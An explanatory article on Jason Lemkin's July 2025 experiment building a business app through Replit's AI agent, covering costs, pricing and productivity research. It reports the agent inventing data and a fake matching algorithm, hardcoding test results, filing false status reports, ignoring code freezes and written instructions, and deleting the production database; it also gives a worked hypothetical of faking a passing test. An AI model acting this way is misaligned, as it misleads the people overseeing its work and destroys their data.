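# Jason Lemkin's July 2025 vibe coding experiment with Replit

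## What Lemkin set out to build, and why he was enthusiastic

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, an American investor in software companies, tried to build a commercial business application without writing any code. He typed instructions in plain English to Replit's AI agent, tried out what it produced and asked for changes. His almost daily posts on X, with their screenshots, are nearly all the evidence for what happened. They are incomplete because, as The Stack pointed out, he published neither his exact instructions nor the whole sequence of events. The experiment is best known for his report on 18 July that the agent had deleted the app's database, but it began as a fairly serious attempt to find out whether someone who knows business software well and cannot program could now build it alone.

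Lemkin founded SaaStr, which started in 2012 as a blog. It is named after SaaS, "software as a service", meaning programs that customers rent by subscription and use over the internet. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database, faked data, told fibs* (2025) describes SaaStr as an online community and events business for entrepreneurs who want to start SaaS companies. Lemkin also invests in such companies. He leads seed-stage investments at SaaStr Fund, a venture capital firm in Palo Alto, according to TechTarget's *Replit AI agent snafu 'shot across the bow' for vibe coding*. The notes to a podcast episode, 20VC's *How Do All Providers Deal with Anthropic Dependency Risk* (2025), list Algolia and Talkdesk among his holdings. Writing on SaaStr some months after the experiment, he put the events business at eight figures and the fund's new capital at more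 than $100 million, so he could have hired developers instead.

Lemkin says he is not a developer, although Fortune (2025) misleadingly introduced him as a software engineer. He had long commercial experience, having co-founded EchoSign, an electronic-signature company, and sold it to Adobe. So he had a good idea of what finished business software must do, but little ability to check the code.

Lemkin used a method called "vibe coding", a term that Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher and co-founder of OpenAI, had coined only five months earlier, on 2 February 2025 (Arron R., *Replit Vibe Coding*, 2026). A vibe coder tells an AI in ordinary language what the software should do, and judges the result by using it rather than by reading the code. People also use the term more loosely. Fortune's explanation, for example, includes developers who hand much of the implementation to an AI in conversation.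 Those developers could presumably step in when something breaks, whereas Lemkin could not do so by reading code.

### Replit's agent in July 2025

Replit, a company in Foster City, California, lets people build software in a web browser. Its AI system, Replit Agent, writes, runs and tests an application from the user's written prompts, then puts it online. The company advertised itself as "the safest place for vibe coding" and aimed at people who could not program. The Register found it promoting the story of an operations manager "with 0 coding skills" who had saved his employer $145,000 with software he had built. At a VentureBeat conference, Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, described how a non-developer could make a live polling app in 15 minutes from a written prompt. He suggested the user could get a coffee while the agent set up the databases, login system and quality checks.

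In practice, building an app took repeated rounds of prompting and testing. The user writes a prompt, and the agent turns it into code, runs the code and reports the result. The agent can also run unit tests, which automatically check individual parts of a program. The user then clicks through the app looking for faults, which software companies call quality assurance (QA), and writes another prompt about whatever is broken. Once the app seems good enough, the user deploys it, putting it online for other people to use. Two optional settings raised the price. Extended thinking made the agent reason for longer, and the high-power model setting made it use a stronger model.

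An app that stores information needs more care. A live application keeps its real data in a production database. Professional teams normally build and test against a development database, a separate copy where mistakes do not affect the real data. Replit did not yet separate the two automatically in July 2025; Masad announced that change after Lemkin had lost his data. Teams may also declare a code freeze at delicate moments, a period when nobody may change the software. Replit's agent offered rollback, which returns an application to an earlier saved state. According to Replit's quick-start guide, as quoted by The Stack, a rollback discarded everything after the chosen point, including database changes and the agent's record of the conversation.

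In Replit's later customer story, *Jason Lemkin Transforms SaaStr with Replit*, Lemkin says he deliberately did very little research before choosing Replit and asked his followers on Twitter (now X) for advice. His one firm requirement was to get from idea to working product in a single environment. Technical people answered that Replit suited him because the database, hosting and storage for access keys were built in, whereas with rival tools he would have to find and connect a database himself. This was sensible advice for someone without a developer, but the built-in setup also meant that the agent writing his code could reach his live data.

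Replit's agent used Anthropic's language models. The Stack reported that it used a combination of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4, while Lemkin mentioned only "Claude" in a podcast summary on SaaStr. Opus 4 was new at the time, and Fortune reported that it had coded on its own for nearly seven hours on one complex project. Fortune (2026) reported that by March 2026, AI was generating between 70 and 90 percent of the code at Anthropic, and Spotify's co-chief executive said the company's best developers had not written a line of code since December.

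### From a rough copy to a serious product

Lemkin started "just for fun" by building a simplified, throwaway copy of Cluely, an AI assistant that gives users suggestions during live conversations. The copy was easy to build but rough, and he said it "sort of" worked. It was enough for his purpose, which was to learn how Replit behaved.

Then he started again, "this time for real". The new product had to be something businesses would pay for and could not already get elsewhere. He would build it entirely in Replit, without a developer, using what TechSpot describes as only plain English prompts. *Replit’s AI Agent Wipes Company’s Codebase During Vibecoding Session* (Gil, Gizmodo) describes the rough goal as a functional app in 30 days.

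Accounts of the app's purpose differ, including Lemkin's own. SaaStr's *The LIVE Complete Guide to Vibe Coding Without a Developer*, the write-up of a workshop he gave later, describes a matchmaking platform for founders and VPs. It would use SaaStr's records and relationships to make connections that nobody else could offer, with an elaborate algorithm to match people. SaaStr's *We’ve Now Shipped 3 Vibe Coded Apps to Production* describes the same project as an executive contact database that he tried to turn into a full CRM (customer relationship management software, which companies use to keep track of the people they deal with). He planned to include advanced filtering, a map of who knew whom, and automated "data enrichment", which fills in missing details about each person. Fast Company gives the plainest description, in a passage reproduced in the blog post *Cuando la IA borra tu base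 de datos*. It says Lemkin was building a front end, the part of an application that users see and click on, for a database of business contacts.

All three descriptions involve a database of executives and software for finding the right person. A service that matches founders with executives needs contact records, a way to filter them and enough detail about each person to make a match, so someone looking at the half-built app could have described it as any of the three.

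Some evidence from July supports the matchmaking version. Gil lists a fake algorithm among the first week's troubles, which the agent created in parallel so that the app would seem to work, and a simple contact list has little use for an algorithm. Still, the plan may have been less ambitious than Lemkin later suggested. His two fuller descriptions both date from after the failure and appear in articles warning readers not to start with anything too complicated. The Stack described the app more modestly, as a swiftly created pet project.

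Lemkin seems to have had the idea long before the tool existed. In Replit's customer story, he says he had wanted since 2013 to build an app matching members of the SaaStr community with opportunities. He says he paid what he calls a great development team $50,000 to build it, and they could not finish. The figure is his own claim, made in a piece of Replit's advertising. The story does not expressly identify the 2013 app with the one he began in July, though matching SaaStr's members is the core of both. If they are the same project, or close to it, Lemkin gave the agent a job that paid professionals had already failed to finish, which makes it a harder test than a first serious attempt would usually be.

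### The calendar

Lemkin numbered the days of his experiment, but press reports have not always counted them the same way. TechTarget dates Day 4 to 13 July and Day 8 to 17 July, which makes 10 July Day 1 and puts the deletion, which Lemkin posted about on 18 July, on Day 9. Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze* and California Insider's *AI Coding Platform Deletes Entire Company Database, Then Denies It* also put it on Day 9.

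Gil dates the first posts to 11 July and the deletion to Day 8. The Register dates a post that Lemkin labelled Day 7 to 17 July, a day later than it would be by TechTarget's count, though time zones may fully explain the difference. Lemkin has spoken of 10 days. Business Insider called it a 12-day experiment, which from 10 July would run to the 21st and include the days after the deletion, when he was back at work with the agent. The best evidence for a 10 July start is a blog post from the 12th in which Lemkin says he is two and a half days into the serious project. He could not have been that far in if he had begun on the 11th.

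### The post of 12 July

That post, on SaaStr, is the fullest record of his state of mind before things went wrong, and he was delighted. He had made a prototype in a few hours and thought it was "pretty, pretty cool". He wrote that you could produce an app more or less by imagining it in a prompt. The agent did part of its own QA, with some help from the user, and he could then put the app online without leaving Replit. He described pressing Deploy and watching the app go live as a "pure dopamine hit".

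This would understandably impress a man who had once paid $50,000 for an app he never got. He praised the speed and the pleasure of the process, but nothing in that praise shows that either of his apps was ready for customers. He wrote near the top of the post that getting software into commercial shape was a different matter. He thought the serious project was perhaps 5 to 10 percent done. At a steady pace, it would have taken between 25 and 50 days in all, so his 30-day goal was optimistic but not absurd. Software seldom advances at a steady pace, though, and Lemkin later wrote that all his apps hit a wall at around 80 to 85 percent.

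Much of the post argues that no app a non-engineer vibe coded in a few hours, or even a week, was going to replace a major business product. People on X were then asking why anyone should pay for Slack, the workplace chat service, or Notion, a tool for notes and shared documents, when they could vibe code their own. Lemkin pointed to signature services such as DocuSign and Adobe Sign, the successor to his own EchoSign, which had looked simple at first but had grown over the years into thousands of separate workflows. He could vibe code a few of those, but not thousands, and certainly not while also making them secure and handling every odd case that real users would find. Buying was also cheaper, since Notion cost at most $20 a month and he had already spent ten times that on his own unfinished app.

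He did see room for vibe coding in prototypes, internal tools and learning, and in new products built from a workflow and a database, particularly niche ones that nobody yet sold. His own project belongs in that last group. He was not trying to rebuild Slack, so the choice was consistent with his doubts. But the standard he set went beyond his own advice. He wrote that he would still buy software that has to work flawlessly when the biggest customer calls at three in the morning, yet he was asking the agent for an enterprise-grade product that strangers would pay for, and those customers need the same reliability.

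Lemkin offered as proof that the change was real the growth in Replit's revenue from $10 million to $100 million a year in about half a year, which SaaStr's *The $10M-$100M ARR Sprint* also celebrated. That growth is good evidence that a great many people were paying to try the tool, but much weaker evidence of how many finished anything. *Inside Replit's path to $100M ARR* (Poyar, 2025) gives Masad's figures of more than two million apps made in six months and 100,000 of them hosted in production, or at most one in twenty. Plenty of the others were no doubt experiments that nobody meant to finish, like the Cluely copy.

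These reservations did not slow him down. He ended the post by saying he would keep vibe coding, and keep paying for other people's software too. By Day 7 he was calling Replit the most addictive app he had ever used, at least since childhood, in a post that also added up what it was costing him.

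## What the experiment cost, and what he expected it to cost

Lemkin started the project without a budget or a usage alert, and he joined Replit just after it changed its prices. He paid $25 a month for its Core plan, which included some use of the agent. Replit charged any use beyond that to his credit card, under a rule it had introduced in January 2024.

### How Replit charged

Until June 2025 Replit charged a flat $0.25 for each checkpoint, a point at which the agent saved its work. A small edit took one checkpoint, and a larger job might take several. Replit announced a change to "effort-based" pricing in an email to customers, which zahirbmirza (2025) copied to the forum Hacker News in *Replit just changed their Pricing*. Each request would end in one checkpoint, priced by how much work the agent had done. Replit expected simple requests to cost less than 25 cents and warned that complex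 ones might cost more, but gave no upper limit. It also introduced extended thinking and a high-power model, which users could switch on for individual requests, but the email gave no prices for them.

Replit's changelog entry *July 4, 2025* (2025) confirms that each run has a single checkpoint. According to Replit's *Effort-Based Pricing Recap*, the new pricing applied to new users from 18 June and began reaching everyone else on 2 July. Lemkin first used Replit in July, so he was presumably on the new pricing from the start.

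Other customers learned what the two settings cost by trying them. One user in the forum thread *Really not a fan of "effort based pricing"* thought extended thinking cost little more than the ordinary mode, while another had paid $32 for a failed repair attempt by the high-power model. A user in *Who is going to pay $5 or more per prompt!?* reported spending $150 in a day testing the high-power model, including $18.76 on a single prompt. These reports make Lemkin's own charges more believable.

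Meyer explains in *Replit's Existential Problem* why such bills are hard to predict. AI companies charge for tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes, and nobody can know in advance how many tokens an agent will use to respond to a message. Someone who cannot program is also likely to ask more of the agent and to prompt it less efficiently. Meyer is not a neutral observer, since he runs a coding platform for schools with features modelled on the old Replit, but his point about tokens is sound.

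Replit also made a billing error while Lemkin was building. For a little over six hours on 11 July, it miscalculated checkpoint charges and overcharged about 6 percent of paying users. The company promised to refund them and gave everyone who had used the new pricing $10 in credit. Lemkin did not mention a refund on Day 7, and it is not clear whether the error affected him. Plushcap (2025), a site that summarises company blogs, dates Replit's apology to 13 July and notes that heavy users were worried about the cost of large projects and long chats, both of which Lemkin had.

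### The charges he reported

In his Day 7 post on SaaStr, Lemkin listed what individual sessions cost. His monthly plan covered an early 20-minute session. A later two-minute session cost $2.45, and the agent took five actions and produced 192 lines of code. Another two-minute session cost $1.93, although the agent took 12 actions, produced 205 lines and used both extended thinking and the high-power model. The two sessions cost about $1.23 and 97 cents a minute, hence his rule of thumb that the top settings cost roughly $1 a minute, "maybe a bit more".

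Four minutes of work is a very small sample for a rule of thumb. Oddly, the cheaper session also used the expensive settings and produced more output. Lemkin said it cost less because it was shorter and more focused, but by his own figures both sessions lasted two minutes.

His running totals are harder to follow. In SaaStr's 12 July post, he said he had spent about $200, giving the period as both two and a half days and the past 72 hours. On Day 7 he wrote that, three and a half days into "my latest project", he had found $607.70 in charges beyond the $25 plan. He added that he had spent "another $200+ yesterday alone".

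If he counted both totals from the same start, he spent about $400 in the day between them. That is possible, since it would take less than seven hours of agent work at $1 a minute. But he described a $200 day as remarkable, so a $400 day would surely have deserved a mention too. The billing error does not explain the jump, because it happened in the first two and a half days. More likely, the $200 was a rough figure, or he counted the three and a half days from a later point, perhaps leaving out days when he did little. The answer is not clear from his posts, and $607.70 is the only exact total he gave.

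### From $607.70 to $8,000

A charge of $607.70 over three and a half days comes to about $174 a day, or $5,200 over a 30-day month. Lemkin's own four-phase budget adds up to nearly the same amount. The daily rates in the last column are calculated from his figures.

| Phase | Days | Budget | Per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning and architecture | 1–5 | $865 | $173 |
| Core development | 6–18 | $2,250 | $173 |
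| Integration and testing | 19–25 | $1,400 | $200 |
| Polish and deployment | 26–30 | $900 | $180 |
| Total | 30 days | $5,415 | $181 |

The budget mostly assumes that he would keep spending at the rate of his first few days for a month. He described core development as the phase "where the real money gets spent", but he budgeted no more per day for it than for planning. The total was still well above what he had reason to expect on 12 July, when he had spent $200 to get 5 to 10 percent of the way, which implied a cost of $2,000 to $4,000 for the whole app.

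Then he dropped the $5,415 figure and said he would probably spend $8,000 in the month. That would take about $267 a day, well above his average and more than the previous day's $200 or so, a rate that would come to $6,000 a month. He gave no calculation for the increase, but justified it by the ambition of the project. He was building to a commercial standard, learning as he went, revising constantly and using Claude for every part of the job. These are reasonable grounds for a larger budget, but they don't explain why he chose $8,000.

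Two other figures in the post come closer to $8,000. He allowed 30 to 45 days for the project, and 45 days at $174 a day would cost about $7,800, though that is for the whole app, not one month. He had also exchanged messages with a chief technology officer who was attempting something similar and had spent $4,000 on Replit in two weeks, or about $286 a day. A heavy user could therefore spend $8,000 a month. At $1 a minute, that would buy about 133 hours of agent work, or nearly four and a half hours a day.

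Lemkin later wrote about the projection as if it had happened. "I was spending $8,000 a month on Replit," he said in SaaStr's article on its three finished apps. That may be right as a rate of spending in the last days before the deletion, but he cannot have paid that much by then. Eight or nine days at $174 to $267 a day would come to roughly $1,400 to $2,400. He does not appear to have published a final bill for July, and the refund Replit promised would complicate the total anyway. *SaaStr runs two AI VPs for $254 per month*, a second-hand account of SaaStr's later costs, puts the bill for six working agents at $2,324 a month.

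### The comparison with hiring developers

Lemkin thought even $8,000 was a bargain. He wrote that a development team would cost $50,000 to $150,000 and take three to six months, whereas he expected to spend $8,000 to $10,000 over 30 to 45 days. He called this a tenfold improvement in cost and speed. Tenfold is a fair estimate for cost, since by his ranges the experiment would be five to nearly 19 times cheaper, but it would be only two to six times faster. Towards the end of the post, he raised his estimate for the alternative to $150,000 and as long as 12 months, which made the experiment look even better.

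The comparison assumes a finished product, and he put the chance of getting one at only 50/50. Those odds weaken his case but don't defeat it. If half of such attempts fail and each attempt costs $8,000 to $10,000, each finished app would cost $16,000 to $20,000, still far less than the cheapest team. Hired teams also fail, as his own earlier one had.

The larger flaw in the comparison is that it leaves out his own time. According to SaaStr's vibe coding page, he worked "100+ straight hours" before the agent deleted the database, or about 11 hours a day. At $1 a minute, 100 hours of agent work would have cost $6,000, far more than he is likely to have paid by then, so he probably spent most of those hours typing, testing and waiting for the agent to fix its earlier repairs. Thirty days at that pace would take more than 330 hours. He would save about $42,000 compared with hiring the cheapest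 team, or roughly $126 per hour of his own work, which is not much for someone running a venture fund and an events business. Supervising contractors would also have taken some of his time, though presumably not 11 hours a day.

He also expected "full control and understanding of every line". He could not have had that without being able to read the code, and he later admitted that the app rested on architectural decisions he did not fully understand. The app never launched. On Day 7 he conceded that Replit seemed much more expensive than using Claude directly, but thought the extra cost was probably worth it for someone who could not code.

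### Why he kept paying

The bill did not deter him, partly because he found Replit addictive. He thought about vibe coding in the middle of the night and checked his app on his phone at dinner. He had dropped "tons of other things" to make time for it, and Harry Stebbings, who hosts the 20VC podcast, had noticed that Lemkin was slower to reply. "I need the hit," Lemkin wrote. Months later, in *Jason Lemkin Transforms SaaStr with Replit*, he compared using Replit to gaming, but said that "instead of wasting your life, you can bring new things into the world".

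Thomas (2026), in *Breaking the Spell of Vibe Coding*, an essay on the AI education site fast.ai, compares vibe coding to gambling. Psychologists use "flow" for the absorption people feel when a task suits their skill and they can tell how well they are doing. Gambling researchers use "dark flow" for a similar absorption without those conditions. A modern slot machine may take 20 cents, pay back 15 and play a celebratory noise, so the player feels like a winner while losing five cents. Thomas argues that vibe coding can work the same way, because the agent's visible effort and the amount of code feel like progress, while the user may not find out for weeks whether the code is any good.

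Much of Thomas's argument fits Lemkin, whose session figures counted actions, files and lines of code but didn't measure whether the app worked. But Thomas argues by analogy and from the experience of a few programmers, not from a study of people like Lemkin. Lemkin was also unusually open about his odds and spending for someone under an illusion, and people often call things addictive when they just like them a lot.

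Thomas relies on a trial by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, as evidence that people misjudge their own productivity. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes how 16 experienced developers were recruited to do 246 real tasks on software projects they already knew well. The researchers randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid AI. The developers predicted that AI would cut their time by 24 percent and afterwards believed it had done so by 20 percent, but the tasks took 19 percent longer with AI.

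The developers' mistaken belief that AI had sped them up is more relevant to Lemkin than the slowdown. They could read every line of the code and still got the direction of the effect wrong. The slowdown is weak evidence about his case because they had worked on their projects for five years on average, whereas he could not have built his app at all without AI.

In February 2026, METR (2026) reported on a second experiment, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Developers returning from the original trial were now an estimated 18 percent faster with AI, and new recruits 4 percent faster, although both margins of error included the possibility of no effect. METR thought the true gain was probably larger, because many developers refused to take part if they might have to work without AI, and 30 to 50 percent of those who did take part said they had held back some tasks for the same reason.

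So AI probably did speed up experienced developers by early 2026, but their own estimates remained doubtful. In a survey published that May, 349 technical workers typically told METR (2026) that AI had made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. METR's researchers looked closely at seven people who reported gains of tenfold or more, the size of gain Lemkin hoped for. They could inspect public work from only two, and concluded that both had overstated the gain.

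### Complaints after Agent 3

Other Replit customers were less happy with their bills, especially after the company released a new version, Agent 3, on 10 September 2025. Replit advertised it as faster and more cost-effective, but The Register's *Replit infuriating customers with surprise cost overruns* reported that many users found some jobs took longer, passed through more checkpoints and cost surprisingly more, particularly when the agent was changing an existing app. One user thought the agent was using several "subagents" to plan, review and check code, and that Replit was charging for all of it.

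On Replit's forum, a contributor to *Thoughts on Agent 3, Replit's Pricing, and Target Audience* had spent over $200 in a week on five changes, mostly to fix problems the agents had caused. Steve (2025), in *Summary of Replit issues*, collected 26 posts and reported that many users' bills had jumped five to twenty times. He had ChatGPT write the summary, and satisfied customers seldom post about their bills, so his range is not a reliable average. Some users objected less to the prices than to being unable to see them. A contributor to *Agent 3 Cost* complained that Replit hid a chat's running total and could let the agent work for 200 minutes before presenting a large bill for code that had gone wrong after five minutes.

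Replit began showing costs in real time while the agent worked, as its *October 10, 2025* (2025) changelog records. According to its current billing guide, Replit also offers a free mode for everyday work and asks for confirmation before starting anything the user must pay for.

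## How the agent's failures accumulated from 12 to 17 July

By 12 July Lemkin was spending about 80 percent of his time on QA, according to *Replit's AI Agent Goes Rogue* (Rebholz, 2025), a timeline of his X posts on the website of Evoke Security, a security vendor. Yet a delighted SaaStr post from the same day praised Replit for doing its own QA, "at least partially". Heavy testing was not in itself a bad sign, however. After finishing several apps, Lemkin told a SaaStr workshop to expect to spend 60 percent of the time on testing.

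Rebholz gives a date for almost every fault that followed, and several news reports list the same faults by Lemkin's day numbers. They all worked from the same posts, so their agreement is good evidence of what Lemkin reported and when, but no evidence of what the agent did.

### Five days of faults

On 13 July the app stopped working, and Lemkin noticed that he was fixing the same problems repeatedly. The agent had added invented people to the data, apparently to get past a fault, and was overwriting the app's database without asking him. Gil's list for Day 4, probably 13 July, includes the invented people and fake database entries, as well as fake reports and the agent's overwriting of the app itself to fix bugs. So Lemkin knew five days before the deletion that the agent could change his stored data without permission.

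Lemkin got the app working again on 14 July and was briefly cheerful. Then he found more made-up data, began to call the agent's behavior "lying", and worried that it would overwrite his code "again and again". He also reported the parallel, fake algorithm, which Gil places by Day 4 and could belong to either date. This was the worst fault so far for an app meant to match people, because a page full of matches was no longer evidence that the matching worked.

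On 15 July Lemkin began to isolate each day's changes so that if a day went badly, he would lose only that day's work. This was sensible and fairly close to what a professional team would do. But it could protect him only if he knew which day's version was sound, and the agent's invented results made that hard to tell.

The next day he realised that he was now testing just to find out what was broken. He also learned that the agent had made up test results, using hardcoded data (values typed straight into the program) where the test needed the app's real data. The agent called its behaviour "lazy and deceptive" and apologised for doing what he had "explicitly" told it not to do. Gil puts this on Day 7, the same day number as Lemkin's post about how addictive Replit was.

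On the night of 16 July, Lemkin was still wondering whether a code freeze would hold and whether the agent would mislead him again. The next morning he found more fabrications. In a post that TechTarget dates to 17 July, he wrote that the agent "was lying and being deceptive all day". He said it had covered up bugs with fake data and fake reports and, worst of all, had lied about a unit test. One report on the system's performance wrongly stated that almost everything was working, according to heise online's *Artificial intelligence*.

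By then Lemkin had started calling the agent "Replie". Tom's Hardware reports that he had it write an apology email and found lies or half-truths in that too. He still ended the day fairly positive. He liked the agent's writing and how it responded when he tried out ideas on it.

The Register dates the "lying" post to the 18th, whereas Runtime's *The dark side of the AI coding boom* puts the cover-ups on the day before a Thursday evening, which would be the 16th. Time zones may again account for some of the difference. According to Lemkin's own posts, the agent had been inventing data and overwriting his work since the 13th, before either date, although TechTarget has things going seriously wrong only on Day 8 and The Register describes a sudden change of mood.

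In a LinkedIn video, Lemkin described another fault, a database of 4,000 fictional people, compared with the 1,206 real executives in his records. He made the video after the weekend that followed the deletion, so the agent may have created some or all of these people after 17 July.

### How an error can disappear without a repair

Suppose a founder searches the matching page for sales executives in Chicago and gets no results. The database holds 12 of them, but it records their job as "VP, Sales", and the search looks for "VP Sales" without the comma. Lemkin sees only an empty page and types something like "matching shows no results, fix it".

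The proper repair is to make the search ignore the comma. But the agent can also fill the page by adding three invented people with the job title "VP Sales", or by leaving the broken search alone and writing a parallel, fake algorithm that displays the same five names whatever the founder asks for. Either way, the page is no longer empty, and the agent has done what the prompt literally asked. When someone searches for finance executives the next day, the comma causes trouble again and the old fault seems to have come back.

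A unit test that runs the Chicago search and checks that the answer is 12 ought to catch this. The broken search returns 0, so the test fails. But if Lemkin tells the agent to make the test pass, the agent can replace the search in the test with the number 12. The test then compares 12 with 12 and passes however broken the search is.

This example is made up, and Lemkin's posts do not show which shortcut the agent took for which bug, but the general pattern is well known. IT Revolution's *Vibe Coding Failure Patterns and Solution Guide* (2025) lists the "tests are passing" lie, in which an agent reports that every test has passed when the code does not compile or no tests exist. The guide rates its severity as high, one step below failures that can destroy code or data.

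Lemkin said on the 20VC podcast that Claude's main goal is to solve the problem and satisfy the user, so it tries honestly the first time. SaaStr's summary quotes him as saying, "Ask twice, it begins to cheat," and he said that at the third request it makes things up. This theory fits a week in which he kept asking for the same repairs, but it is an impression that he did not back with measurements. A fault that survives two attempts is also likely to be hard to fix, so the third attempt would often go worse anyway.

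### Why written rules did not stop the agent

Lemkin gave the agent standing instructions in replit.md, a file that a Replit project can include for this purpose. After the deletion, he posted a message in which the agent quoted two of them, "NO MORE CHANGES without explicit permission" and an instruction to show all proposed changes before making them. Hackaday (2025) reproduced the wording. Lemkin also says he gave eleven warnings in capital letters, but accounts differ on what these forbade. The Register mentions them just after the fictional people, while a report in the AI Incident Database says they were instructions not to change any code.

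Neither replit.md nor instructions in capitals could block a forbidden change. The model receives the file as text, along with the conversation and parts of the code, and generates its next action from all of it. An instruction in the file makes a forbidden change less likely but cannot rule it out, because nothing else in the system checks the action against the instruction. A database permission does not depend on what the model generates. If the agent's account has no right to delete records, the database will reject any command to delete them.

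According to SaaStr, Replit offered no such lock, and enforcing a real code freeze was "simply impossible". It also had no planning-only mode in which a user could talk to the agent without letting it change anything. Lemkin therefore had to put every question to an agent that could edit the app, and it could easily take "why is this page empty?" as a request to fill the page. After the deletion, he tried again to impose a freeze. On 20 July he posted that there was no way to enforce one in apps like Replit. Seconds later, in their first conversation of the day, the agent broke the freeze again.

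SaaStr's description of this as a problem with all vibe coding platforms is too broad if it includes the tools professional developers use. Nolan (2026) reports in *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database* that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, lets users specify actions that it may not take without asking them. A reader who had tried Cursor and Windsurf, two other coding tools, commented under the Tom's Hardware article that both wait for approval of each code change by default. Lemkin could not have judged most of the changes, so approval would have helped him less than it helps a developer, but he could have refused all changes during a freeze.

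### The shared database and the limits of clicking

Replit did not yet provide a separate development database, where invented people would have done little harm. The agent therefore added them alongside the real executives, and any data it overwrote was the only working copy. Lemkin says he did not know this. After the question "Our fault?", SaaStr's account of the incident reads, "We never thought preview and dev databases would be … the same single database."

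Lemkin was partly at fault. He said on 20VC that he had learned "from day one" to keep preview, staging and production servers apart, so he knew the practice and assumed that Replit followed it. That assumption was reasonable on 10 July, given how Replit advertised itself, but much less so after the 13th, when he had seen the agent overwrite his data. He later said, in posts reported by heise online, that this was a demo app with real data in it. No paying customers were relying on that data.

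Lemkin also had few ways to check the agent's work. Someone who does not read code can look at the screen and read the agent's reports, but by the 17th both were unreliable. The unit tests should have given him a third check, but the agent wrote and ran those too. He thinks this is the main difference between people like him and developers, whom coding agents also mislead but who "just shut it down" after one small test.

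Lemkin could have checked the agent's reports without reading code. He knows many software executives, so he could have kept a list of 20 real ones outside Replit, then searched the database for them and counted its records every evening. A sudden increase in the count would have exposed the fictional people. Checks like these would not have found the cause of a fault, but he would have learned sooner that the agent's reports were wrong.

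### Was the agent lying?

Lemkin called most of this "lying", and in the LinkedIn video he said the agent "finally admitted it lied on purpose".

The agent's admission is poor evidence that it made anything like a decision to deceive. A language model answers questions about its past behaviour as it answers any others, by generating text that plausibly follows from the conversation. Torsten Volk, an industry analyst, told TechTarget that it "just predicts what 'sounds right'". When a user accuses it of lying and demands an explanation, a confession sounds right whether or not the accusation is true.

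Lemkin seems to have demanded many explanations from the agent. In *Do not yell at the language model*, Goedecke infers from the repeated talk of lying that Lemkin routinely pressed the agent about its mistakes until it said it had made everything up. Goedecke admits he is reading between the lines, but Lemkin's request for the apology email supports the inference. The email also weakens Lemkin's own position, because he thought it contained untruths, and if the agent's apology was unreliable, so was its description of itself as "lazy and deceptive".

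Goedecke argues that forcing a model to confess its mistakes leads it to make more. A model's earlier messages strongly influence its later ones, so a conversation full of admitted mistakes pushes it to act like an incompetent assistant. He suggests correcting a mistake briefly and moving on, starting a new conversation, or going back and rewriting the prompt that came before the mistake. He cites no experiment, and the size of the effect is unknown. From experience, Lemkin similarly advised opening a new window and starting a new agent after three requests.

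Other critics would drop the word "lie" altogether. One reader of the Tom's Hardware article asked why people did not simply call these things bugs. But an ordinary bug leaves a page blank or crashes the app, so the user knows that something needs attention. The agent's inventions filled the blank page and turned a failed test into a pass, which hid the fault from the only person checking. The effect on him was much the same as that of a lie, even if nobody intended to deceive him.

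Lemkin partly came to share this view. Within days he was putting the word in quotation marks, and he told Fortune that all AIs "lie" and that this was "as much a feature as a bug". On 20VC he suggested it was more accurate to say that Claude "speaks truthfully about facts … it has made up", which is a better description than lying on purpose. He later returned to stronger language in a SaaStr article on what he had learned from building more than ten apps, calling the agent an ally but also a "pathological liar".

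### The prompts nobody has seen

The Stack's complaint about the unpublished prompts matters most for the invented data. Made-up people would have been a normal response if Lemkin had asked the agent to fill a page so that he could judge the layout, but a serious fault if he had asked it to find out why a search failed and to add nothing. Vibe coding tools often invent data, and Lemkin later warned beginners that a first version would be full of it. He says he never asked for the made-up people. His screenshots show the agent agreeing with him, but for the reasons above this adds very little support to his account.

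Masad confirmed that the agent had deleted the data and acknowledged the complaints about code freezes, but he did not address the invented people or the hardcoded tests in his published replies. The only public evidence for those is Lemkin's account and the screenshots he selected, though Replit presumably had the full record.

Lemkin's account is still probably right in outline. He posted his complaints as the faults occurred, when he was still recommending Replit to his followers and had no obvious reason to make it look bad. The complaints also describe things that coding agents are known to do. It is unclear how far his prompts encouraged the faults. The Stack was harsher, and wondered whether he was gullible or "trolling for engagement".

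### Lemkin's own diagnosis

Lemkin later took a good share of the blame. He told the SaaStr workshop that his matching algorithm had been too complex to debug, so he could not find out why it broke or be sure that it worked when it seemed to. He had also put the whole app on one or two pages, so he could not isolate a fault or roll back one feature without disturbing the rest. And he had wasted "countless hours" because he believed the agent's reports that features were working perfectly.

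SaaStr's *The brutal truth about "vibe coding" your way to production* describes another mistake, which got much less attention than the deletion. The agent suggested elaborate user permissions as suitable for "proper enterprise software", and Lemkin spent a long time building them. The resulting login system was too complicated to work. It broke and leaked data, though he does not say whose.

He built his next apps differently. For a calculator that estimates a startup's value, he first analysed more than 4,000 investment deals in Claude and reduced the results to three simple tables, so Replit's agent only had to build the pages around them. He gave each major feature its own page. This worked far better, and he finished the calculator in days. But an error, which he attributes to rounding, skewed the valuations of deals under $5 million by 37 percent. The calculator had passed all his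 basic tests, and the error took three weeks to find.

Lemkin's diagnosis better explains why he could not find the faults than why the agent produced them. A simpler app, spread over more pages, would mainly have given the agent fewer failures to cover up. The app would still have shared one database with its own tests, and the agent could still have ignored a code freeze.

Engineers, not just beginners, have also trusted agents too much. In March 2026 Nolan reported that Claude Code had destroyed the live database of engineer Alexey Grigorev, who later wrote that he had "over-relied on the AI agent". An Amazon engineer told Nolan that people there were coming to rely on AI so heavily that they had stopped reviewing the code.

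## Who followed the thread, and how the experiment ended

Lemkin closed his Day 7 post on SaaStr by inviting readers to follow along as he would "either build the next unicorn or go bankrupt trying". Nobody seems to have published a figure for how many did. The only known view count for any of his X posts is for the one announcing the deletion, which had almost 2.5 million views by 23 July, according to California Insider. No view, reply or repost counts are known for his posts of 10 to 17 July, nor is any press coverage from that week. He may still have had a wide audience before the deletion.

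### The audience before 18 July

The advice Lemkin got on Twitter and his messages with the chief technology officer are slight evidence of earlier interest. Harry Stebbings could have noticed Lemkin's slow replies without reading any posts about Replit.

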